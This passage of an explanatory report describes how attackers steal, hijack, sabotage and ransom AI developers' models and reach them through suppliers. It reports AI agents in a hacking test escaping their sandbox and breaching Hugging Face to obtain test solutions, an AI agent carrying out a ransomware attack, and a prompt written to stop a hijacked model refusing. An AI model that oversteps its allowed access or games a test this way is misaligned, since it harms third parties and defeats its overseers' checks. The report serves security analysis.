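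RAND's 20 experts rated spying through people and exploiting weak procedures and careless staff as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main defence is to split up information so that few people know the whole, and at the highest levels of security this means restricting researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who can't talk freely to colleagues probably make slower progress, so a company could reasonably guard its weights against states but its insights only against less capable attackers. The ratings come from a small group, and RAND did not estimate what the theft of a particular insight would cost.

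Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind in technique would need about eight times as much computing. If a leading developer could train a model for $90 million, the developer that is behind would have to spend about $720 million, so stealing all the missing techniques would save it about $630 million. It would save again on its next model, but an attacker that never trains a model would save nothing. This rough estimate exaggerates what one theft could achieve, because two years of progress consist of many separate techniques and researchers publish some of them.

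A stolen insight can also stay useful after stolen weights have lost their advantage to an equally good free model, because the thief can apply it to every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. A thief who obtained this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made each model they trained afterwards more useful. An insight loses its value when someone finds a better technique or when rivals discover or read about the same one. This can take weeks or years, and a thief can't easily predict how long.

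### The engineer who took Google's designs

Linwei Ding's case shows how little stolen know-how can be worth to someone who can't use it. From May 2022, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. In December 2023, shortly before resigning, he downloaded it to his own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the material included designs for Google's own AI chips, details of its networking hardware, and software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. Much of this concerns hardware and so is borderline under RAND's definition of an insight, but a rival building a training cluster would want it.

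While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according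 to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

The restitution is the closest thing to a proven loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the defence argued Google had suffered no actual loss, so the standard sentence was zero to six months. The defence cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his start-up going. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria also treated that range as standard but went above it because he thought it understated how serious the theft was.

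Ding lacked the computing power, data and engineering talent that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a thief needs to profit from an insight. An established developer with the same 2,000 pages might have saved years of work. Ding may also be typical only of the thieves who get caught. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and a careful spy working for a capable company would be less likely to end up in court. The American government evidently still saw a danger, since in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

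### Running a model at someone else's expense

Some attackers want only to use a model temporarily. Many companies run open-weight models on their own machines or use a closed model with a key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. An outsider who finds an unprotected machine or obtains a key can use the model at the company's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that the attackers hijack.

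In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. The count therefore shows how widely attackers search, but not how often they succeed.

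One group of operators went further and sent the decoy full instructions for an automated attacker. They wanted the hijacked model to find new victims, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners on the victims' machines. The instructions allowed the model to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec's researchers found it notable that an operator could hand the whole campaign to a model and would need less skill to run it, although none of the individual methods was new.

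The model's owner pays for all this. If each of the 100,000 steps used 10,000 tokens, a full run would take a billion tokens and cost about $850 at the rate AISI paid in its network tests. If the model runs on a company's own machines, the company loses processing time that it wanted for other work. The operators save the money, but the anonymity is probably worth more to them. A developer that notices the abuse will ban the account it can see, which is the victim's, and the operators can move on to another. The people whose databases they steal may lose far more than $850.

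Hijackers still face the model's safeguards. The operators Symantec described included a long passage meant to persuade a commercial model not to refuse. An open-weight model on a company's own server has only the refusals its developer trained into it, and no developer is monitoring its use. In both cases, the hijacker loses access when the owner changes the key or closes the security gap. Until then, the hijacker may get a better model if the victim upgrades. Hijackers can sometimes reach a model that isn't on general sale, as happened when people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

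### What the weights add

A criminal gang that needs a few billion tokens can use a stolen API key, so it has little reason to try stealing the weights, which might take a state's resources. A company with its own training cluster can get a good part of a rival model's abilities through distillation, and stolen insights would help it with every later model. The weights add most for an attacker who needs a model that nobody sells yet, or who wants to use a leading model heavily for months without its developer or anyone else seeing the prompts. Intelligence services and armies are more likely to have these needs than most criminals.

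| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen insights | Hijacked access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | High; a well-defended developer may require a state-sized operation | About $25,000 per billion tokens at the price assumed above, plus training | Almost nothing for a careless remark; far more for a long spying operation | Very little; the owner of the account or machine pays |
| Hardware needed | Enough accelerators to hold the model, and thousands to use it widely | Accelerators to train the student and to run it | A training cluster for most training techniques; much less for techniques applied to a finished model | An ordinary computer |
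| Safeguards remaining | Only those trained into the model, which the thief can remove | Those the distiller chooses to train in | None; the thief decides what to build | The model's own, plus the developer's monitoring if the model is closed |
| Can the owner cut the attacker off? | No | From new answers, but not from saved answers or the finished student | No | Yes, after noticing |
| How fast the gain ages | Within months, as free models catch up | Within months, unless the distiller repeats it with newer teachers | Anywhere from weeks to years | It lasts until the access ends |

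## What does control of a training cluster give an attacker?

Distillers, departing engineers and account hijackers leave the developer's own work running as before. An attacker who controls a training cluster can also use the machines, stop them, lock their files or corrupt the model they are training. Only using the machines gives the attacker something of immediate value. The other actions benefit the attacker only if the developer pays a ransom or the attacker wants the developer to fall behind.

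### Taking computing time

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that would each rent for $3 an hour. An attacker who secretly used 1,000 of them for 30 days would get computing time worth $2.16 million.

The developer could lose much more than the thief gains. The accelerators training a large model usually work in step, so each has to wait for the slowest. If the theft stretched 30 days of training to 33, the developer would lose $21.6 million of computing, ten times the thief's gain. Engineers would probably investigate such a slowdown, so a careful thief would look for idle machines or ones the developer uses for small experiments.

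A state that can't buy enough chips might want to use the cluster, but the chips would stay in the developer's building, and the developer could cut off access as soon as it noticed. Running a stolen model on 10,000 chips for four months, as in the earlier example, would mean hiding a tenth of the cluster's work all that time. Stolen computing time better suits a criminal who wants a few hundred accelerators for a few days, perhaps to mine cryptocurrency, as the operators who found Symantec's decoy hoped to do.

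### Interrupting a run

Stopping a training run destroys little work, because developers save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, recommends that a checkpoint on a system of 512 GPUs include the weights, the running averages used to adjust them, the number of steps completed and the state of the random-number generators. With these, the run can continue almost as if it had never stopped. The tutorial advises saving every five to ten minutes, first to fast drives inside the machines and then to separate, more durable storage.

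A simple formula gives the cost of an interruption.

Loss = accelerators × hourly price × (hours since the last checkpoint + hours to recover)

When an attacker stops a training cluster, the developer has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint and can't train anything while engineers restart the cluster. Suppose an attacker stops 100,000 accelerators, each costing $3 an hour, one hour after a checkpoint, and recovery takes 12 hours. The developer loses 13 hours of cluster time, which costs 100,000 × $3 × 13, or $3.9 million. If the attacker instead destroyed every copy of a 90-day run on its last day, the developer would have to repeat 2,160 hours of training, which would cost $648 million, excluding recovery time.

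Developers get plenty of practice at recovering, because large clusters break down often. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, reports that a typical GPU runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours (about ten years) between failures. At that rate, a GPU would fail roughly every three hours in a cluster of 30,000. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is also about one every three hours, though many had causes other than a faulty GPU. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

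Newer systems lose little time to each failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training system with 504 GPUs, where a failure destroyed about 59 minutes of work on average and loading the checkpoint took another 33 minutes. The same delay on 100,000 accelerators would cost about $460,000. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), the Chinese company that created TikTok reports that two large training jobs spent up to 97 per cent of their time on productive training. It also reports at most 50 minutes of unproductive time, apparently per incident.

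Even so, the losses add up on the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) puts them at 3 to 5 per cent of GPU time on 32,000 GPUs. Even without an attacker, the same share of the $648 million run would be $19 million to $32 million. Bigger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Opening all the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. In a hypothetical example, a run that had to stop for ten minutes in every 18 would spend only about 44 per cent of its time training. The paper proposes a remedy, and developers who want to train on 100,000 GPUs have to solve this problem anyway. Whatever they build will also reduce the losses from a malicious interruption.

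Engineers can restart training as soon as they replace a broken GPU, but after a break-in they first have to find out what the attacker reached and whether the attacker is still there. If the investigation kept the cluster idle for a week, the loss would be about $51 million, no matter how recent the last checkpoint was. The table applies the formula to this case and several others, including two explained later in this section.

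| What happens to the 100,000 accelerators | Hours lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A failure like the average one on the 504-GPU system | 1.5 | $0.46 million |
| An interruption an hour after a checkpoint, with 12 hours to recover | 13 | $3.9 million |
| The same interruption, but with a week to recover | 169 | $51 million |
| The newest surviving copy is a week old, with 12 hours to recover | 180 | $54 million |
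| Tampering spoils 30 days of work before anyone notices, with 12 hours to recover | 732 | $220 million |
| The attacker destroys every copy on day 90 | 2,160 | $648 million |

The last case is much harder for an attacker to achieve than the others, because the attacker must reach the durable storage and any copies the developer keeps offline, as well as the cluster. The loss also depends on when the attack happens. On day 10, the same attack would destroy only $72 million of work.

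### Holding files to ransom

An attacker who gains nothing from stopping a training run may still be able to demand money to let it resume. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, and in July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported ransomware designed for AI systems. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a program called ENCFORGE that looks for about 180 types of file, including checkpoints, finished weights and training data. The choice of target looks deliberate, because the program's built-in help text gives add-on files for AI models as an example of what an operator might add to the list.

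Sysdig, which calls the operator JADEPUFFER, had already caught it in an earlier attack. In that attack, described in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), an AI agent broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used it to attack a separate database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never stored the key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. Clark can't tell whether the operator owned the address or the model reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to someone else. A person had still chosen the victim and set up the infrastructure, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*.

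After Sysdig published this account, the agent returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE. Its first attempt to install the program failed, but it found another way in less than five and a half minutes. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) says the second attempt succeeded. But The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) notes that Sysdig did not publish the number of files encrypted, so the evidence shows an attempt but not how much damage it did.

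It isn't clear whether ENCFORGE has had a real victim. Sysdig disclosed a single session and did not name an organisation. Clark's first report mentions text planted on the target and a file captured "inside the jail", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy that Sysdig was watching, although Sysdig does not say so. The database server in the earlier attack seems to have belonged to a real organisation, which lost databases and configuration records from it rather than models. Neither account confirms that anyone has lost a model to this ransomware.

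The rebuilding costs in the press coverage also come from Sysdig. Clark estimates $75,000 to $500,000 per model for cloud GPUs over several training runs and the engineers' time, but shows no calculation. The estimate is for a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that a company has trained further on its own data. It is plausible for such a model, though Sysdig sells protection against these attacks and has an interest in making them look expensive. It doesn't apply to frontier models, because the 90-day run in the example costs about 1,300 times as much as the top of Clark's range.

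The interruption formula also covers ransomware if the last checkpoint is replaced by the newest copy that the attacker couldn't reach. Clark recommends offline copies and explains that a victim who has one loses the work done since it was made. He also claims that victims often can't restore encrypted models from backups, but that is true only of victims without a usable backup.

If its offline copy is a week old, a frontier developer loses $54 million. The key would save it 168 hours of repeated training, worth about $50 million, so it should not pay more than that unless the delay would also be costly. If it expects only an even chance that the key works, the limit falls to $25 million. A developer whose offline copy is an hour old has almost no reason to pay. A company that lost both its model and its only copy of the training data would be much worse off, because it would have to collect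 the data again before it could start training.

ENCFORGE can't send files anywhere, so its operator's only leverage over the victim is the encryption. An attacker who first copied a frontier developer's checkpoints could also threaten to publish them. That threat would probably work better against a developer with good backups, because backups don't prevent publication.

### Spoiling a run without stopping it

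Checkpoints are much less help against an attacker who lets a run continue but makes it produce a worse model, because each new checkpoint includes the damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as one way for a state to hold back a rival. It suggests that insiders could tamper with the weights or the training data, or that hackers could quietly degrade the training. Since nobody can predict exactly how a run will turn out, the developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

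The cost depends on how long the tampering goes unnoticed. If engineers discover it after 30 days and have to go back to a checkpoint from before it began, the loss on the example cluster is about $220 million. This assumes they kept such a checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping only the last three, which at ten-minute intervals reaches back about half an hour. That is enough to recover from a broken GPU, but not from tampering that began a week earlier. Keeping one checkpoint a day for the whole run would solve this, though engineers would still have to work out which was the last good one.

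An attacker could do more damage per dollar by spoiling small experiments. Developers test techniques on small models to decide which to use on large ones. Suppose tampering with a one-day, $72,000 test on 1,000 accelerators makes a good technique look useless. If that technique would have cut the cost of the $648 million run by a tenth, the developer wastes almost $65 million. The cluster seems to work normally throughout, so the developer never learns that there is anything to repair or report.

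This kind of sabotage is difficult because the attacker must do enough harm to matter without prompting engineers to investigate, and can't easily find out in advance how much harm would do that. Developers often use smaller runs to forecast how a large one should go, and a clear shortfall would make them look for a cause. They can repeat a surprising experiment on other machines, and rivals' published results may show them that they were wrong to abandon a technique. The attacker may also have to keep access for weeks, which increases the chance of getting caught.

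Insiders have the best opportunity to tamper with training. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and it denied reports that he had caused more than $10 million of damage. ByteDance caught him, so we can't infer from this case how often such tampering succeeds. Tampering can also plant hidden behaviour in a finished model, which is a greater danger to the model's users than to the developer's schedule.

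### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Criminals have little to gain from making a model worse, but a state might gain a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to get far ahead in AI, because the rival might build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost all mental work. A state that built it might be able to disarm or dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other governments would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and try to disable it before it was finished.

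They also argue that attacking a data centre is easier than defending one. A state could start with spying and covert tampering, openly disrupt the cooling or power supply if that failed, and bomb the building as a last resort. Putting data centres deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Each government should therefore expect rivals to wreck any attempt to gain a monopoly, and so should not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

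One objection is that governments may not know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the model inside is about to become dangerous, and an important advance may be a technique that can be described in one sentence. A government could therefore miss the project it feared or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, including by AI systems that would check a rival's code without revealing its secrets, but they call such inspections speculative.

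The nuclear comparison also has a weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack that has already happened. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival over a research project whose results are uncertain. The rival may doubt that anyone would take that risk, particularly if it means bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that bombing is probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. But the harder an attack is to notice, the less it deters. If a developer blames bad luck for a disappointing model, it has no reason to give up, and its government doesn't learn that anyone is willing to stop it.

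Checkpoints are also a problem for the theory. A developer with an offline copy and access to a second cluster can resume training after an attack, so a rival would have to attack repeatedly to stop the project permanently. Each attack would give the developer another chance to find the intruder and improve its defences. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a long enough delay would give governments time to negotiate, and they do present the standoff as temporary. That claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that a rival could disable every dangerous project.

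These objections are strong against MAIM as a stable system of deterrence, but much weaker as evidence that states won't attempt sabotage. A government may want to delay a rival's next military or intelligence model even if it doesn't believe in superintelligence or aim to deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent. Stuxnet was a covert attempt to slow the programme, and it could serve that purpose even though it did not persuade Iran to give the programme up.

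### The value of delay

A state gains time from sabotage, and the developer's repair bill is a poor measure of how much. Suppose an attack costs a developer $54 million in lost training, but the developer rents another cluster and releases its model on schedule. The attacker has gained no time. Now suppose a spoiled $72,000 experiment leads the developer to spend two months on the wrong design. Almost nothing needs repair, because the machines still work. But if the developer was four months ahead of the attacker's country, its lead shrinks to two months.

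Those two months matter little if both countries use their models mainly for office work, but they could matter a lot if the new model would have found weaknesses in the attacker's military networks, because the attacker would have two more months to fix them. A government that fears such a model might reasonably spend more on delaying it than the developer would spend on repairs. Most of the cost of a lost lead to the developer is indirect damage, from customers and governments that turn to a rival.

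Delaying a developer also helps an attacker only if no other developer takes its place. If China held up OpenAI for two months, the American government could use a model from Anthropic or Google. China would have to delay all three at about the same time, which would take several successful operations and make it much harder to pass the results off as bad luck. A commercial rival might need to slow only the market leader to win its customers. A government would gain the most from sabotaging a single project if its rival had put its best researchers and chips into that project, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear the United States might do.

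## How do attackers reach AI developers through their suppliers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share several suppliers, so a government that wanted to delay all three at the same time could do it more easily by attacking one of those suppliers. Frontier developers install software written by strangers, send confidential work to contractors and run their models in other companies' data centres. In 2026 intruders got into a widely used software library, a data contractor and two companies that host AI models.

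### One supplier, several developers

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of stealing something useful from a developer by attacking it directly. For the same money, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of getting into a contractor that works for five developers, and then a 20 per cent chance of finding something useful about each of them. The direct attack produces 0.1 useful thefts on average, and the attack on the contractor produces 0.4 × 5 × 0.2, or 0.4. If the contractor had only one customer, attacking it would produce 0.08, slightly less than attacking the developer directly.

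Data contractors are attractive targets because the instructions they need reveal what a developer is working on. For example, a developer that wants its model to get better at tax law needs lawyers to write problems and grade the model's answers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that recruits such experts, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers.

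Outside organisations that test models may have access to versions without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the Claude models that got into real computer systems during its security tests were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and that they reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually identified four such evaluations, all built by the same partner. Nobody had attacked the partner, but its mistakes affected several tests, and an attacker who got into such a company might be able to use models that refuse very little.

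Attackers can reach companies that host AI models through those companies' own suppliers. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, has more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals first stole account details, billing information and access keys. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and through it reached Fireworks and more of its customers' data. Notion, which makes workspace software, then disconnected its systems from Fireworks and warned that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

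Greig cites Google investigators who saw thieves use stolen access keys to run up more than $100,000 of charges on victims' AI accounts in a single day, and as much as $1 million at some organisations before the victims cut off access. One automated attack of the kind Symantec's decoy attracted would account for only a tiny part of those charges. Google's investigators describe a market in which some groups steal access and others resell it, which helps explain the size of the bills.

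Supply is most concentrated at Nvidia, which dominates the accelerator market. Its chips depend on its own software, so a tampered update could in principle reach most of the world's training clusters. There is no public record of this happening. Developers might catch a tampered update if they tested it before using it in a long training run, and Google would be less exposed because it designs its own AI chips.

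### The LiteLLM package

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections. LiteLLM is a free package that connects applications to AI services from many companies. Programmers and their automated systems typically download it millions of times a day, according to the security company Snyk, cited in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

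On 24 March 2026 attackers published two tampered releases of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the releases stayed up for about 40 minutes and contained code designed to steal passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud accounts. LiteLLM suspects that the attackers got in through one of its own suppliers, Trivy, a security scanner that it used to check its code. Nolan links the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

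The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service, its official ready-to-run version or an older release. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the Google-owned security company Mandiant and published no new version until 30 March. LiteLLM says it found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions and that an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed that finding.

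Estimates of the damage are less certain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. A Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), attributes these figures to the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock and says the attackers collected credentials from all of them.

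The second figure is hard to explain by downloads alone. At an even rate of five million downloads a day, there would be about 139,000 in 40 minutes. Some pipelines may have shared a download, but the count may also include systems that the stolen keys could open, or victims of the Trivy compromise who never installed LiteLLM. In any case, the figure measures how far the attackers could have gone and doesn't show that they used the keys against 2,500 organisations.

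In May somebody tampered with more than 170 other packages in the same way, including one published by the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack says LiteLLM's software was safe because it connects to Mistral's service without using Mistral's package. This kind of tampering mainly harms the developer's customers, who install the package, and doesn't have to involve the developer's models.

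### The breach at Mercor

Mercor confirmed at the start of April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and called in outside investigators (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The company did not answer questions about what the intruders took.

The claims about what was taken from Mercor come mostly from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. An extortionist gains by exaggerating, so the samples are better evidence than either total. They suggest that the gang had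 some of Mercor's data but don't show how much.

It also isn't certain that Lapsus$ got in with keys from the LiteLLM attack. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got the keys. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states as fact that the gang used the LiteLLM compromise, but Mercor has confirmed only that it was affected by the compromise. Nolan found the gang's method unclear.

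Mercor's customers needed to know whether the data revealed their own projects. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that it included customers' datasets and information about secret AI work. Meta was concerned enough to pause its work with Mercor and start its own investigation, a Meta spokesman confirmed to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic declined to comment, according to an extract from that article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

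By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the breach exposed recordings of contractors' job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Some of the claims concern how Mercor ordinarily handled people's data, including an allegation that it unlawfully shared background checks with partners, so the breach is not the only reason for the legal bill.

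No public figure exists for any of these costs. The forensic investigation is direct damage, while the lawsuits and Meta's pause are indirect, because they depended on other people's decisions. The customers' loss is even harder to estimate, because if a competitor learned from Mercor's files what kind of training data Anthropic was buying, it could have copied the idea without anyone noticing. Dina reports that by July Mercor was nevertheless in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025.

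### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic kept the model off general sale because criminals could use the same ability to attack systems. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

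A group of users gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The contractor access was probably more important, because a stranger who knew where to find Mythos would still have needed permission to use it, whereas someone working for a contractor might have found it some other way.

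Anthropic has confirmed much less. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* quotes a spokesperson saying the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. At that point it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. It does not appear to have announced its findings, and it has not publicly confirmed that the Mercor data played any part.

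The sequence from LiteLLM to Mythos therefore has two uncertain links. Lapsus$ may have got into Mercor some other way, and the Mythos group may not have needed the Mercor data. If each link were 80 per cent likely and independent of the other, the whole sequence would be 64 per cent likely. Tom's Hardware says each breach caused the next, which is more than the evidence supports.

If the reports are right, nobody planned the whole sequence of events. TeamPCP wanted credentials that it could sell or use for extortion, Lapsus$ wanted to pressure a rich start-up, and the Mythos users seem to have wanted to try a model they weren't supposed to have. Less than a month passed between the tampered package and Bloomberg's article. A supplier that loses data can't know who will end up using it, and they may have no connection with the thief.

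The group did little with the model, as far as anyone has reported. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group avoided cyberattacks and used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware suggests they did this to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Both accounts depend on Bloomberg's reporting, so Anthropic's logs would be much better evidence of what the group asked for.

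David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. His argument is reasonable. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them did would be 86 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. This case is not evidence of that, because a foreign spy would not necessarily have had a contractor's help.

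### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores models and datasets for much of the AI industry, so an intruder there might reach many developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents they were, says the agents entered through the systems that process datasets and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used.

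Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or application. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. A tampered package could have spread to developers, as LiteLLM's did. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data, an important gap because customers can keep private models and datasets on the site.

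OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders on 21 July. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as explaining that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a test of hacking ability, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions and got into its production database to look for them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution.

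If OpenAI's preliminary account is right, the agents were trying to do well in a test, so they had no reason to demand a ransom or sell the credentials, as a criminal might have done.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, advised users to do the same, hired outside forensic specialists and informed the police. To find out what had happened, its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

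These costs are direct damage, but neither company put a figure on them in its first account. Staff time and outside specialists probably made up most of the total. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, although that is not the same as paying for the damage. The incident would have cost much more if the agents had changed popular models, because Hugging Face would have had to identify and warn everyone who had downloaded them.

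### What attackers could have reached and what they did

Accounts of supplier attacks often give the number of organisations exposed, which can be far larger than the number harmed.

| Case | Possible reach | Known or reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Anyone who installed a tampered release, and whatever their stolen keys could open | Mercor confirmed that the attack affected it; victims had to replace their keys |
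| Mercor | Contractors' personal data and several developers' confidential projects | An investigation, at least seven lawsuits and Meta's pause; no confirmed use of developers' secrets |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Any target that the model could help its users attack | Unauthorised use, reportedly for harmless tasks |
| Hugging Face | Models and datasets that much of the industry relies on | Exposure of internal datasets and credentials, and the work of recovery; no known tampering with public material |
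| Fireworks | More than 10,000 customers | Theft of data and keys from a limited number of accounts, then a second breach that exposed more customer data |

None of these cases has led to a confirmed theft of frontier weights. The people who used Mythos could send it prompts and read the answers, but the model stayed on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Anthropic could end their access by shutting off the route they used, which would not have worked if they had copied the weights.

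Most contractors and evaluators can do their work without the weights, so breaking into one is more likely to yield data or temporary use of a model. An attacker who wanted the weights would have a better chance by attacking a cloud company that runs the developer's models, or by searching stolen keys for one that opens the developer's own storage. The code in the LiteLLM releases collected cloud keys, so a similar attack could be a first step towards stealing weights if a frontier developer installed the package on a machine with keys to the storage that holds them.

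How long stolen credentials remain dangerous depends on who has to replace them. Hugging Face could replace its own as soon as it discovered the theft. After the LiteLLM attack, each victim had to discover that it had been affected and then replace its own keys. In August, almost five months later, some of the stolen keys still worked, according to security researcher Kevin Beaumont, cited by 24tv.ua, even though affected organisations had announced that they had replaced them all. Anyone who obtained one of those keys during the summer could have used it to enter a company that believed the incident was over.

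## How could stolen weights lead to attacks on third parties?

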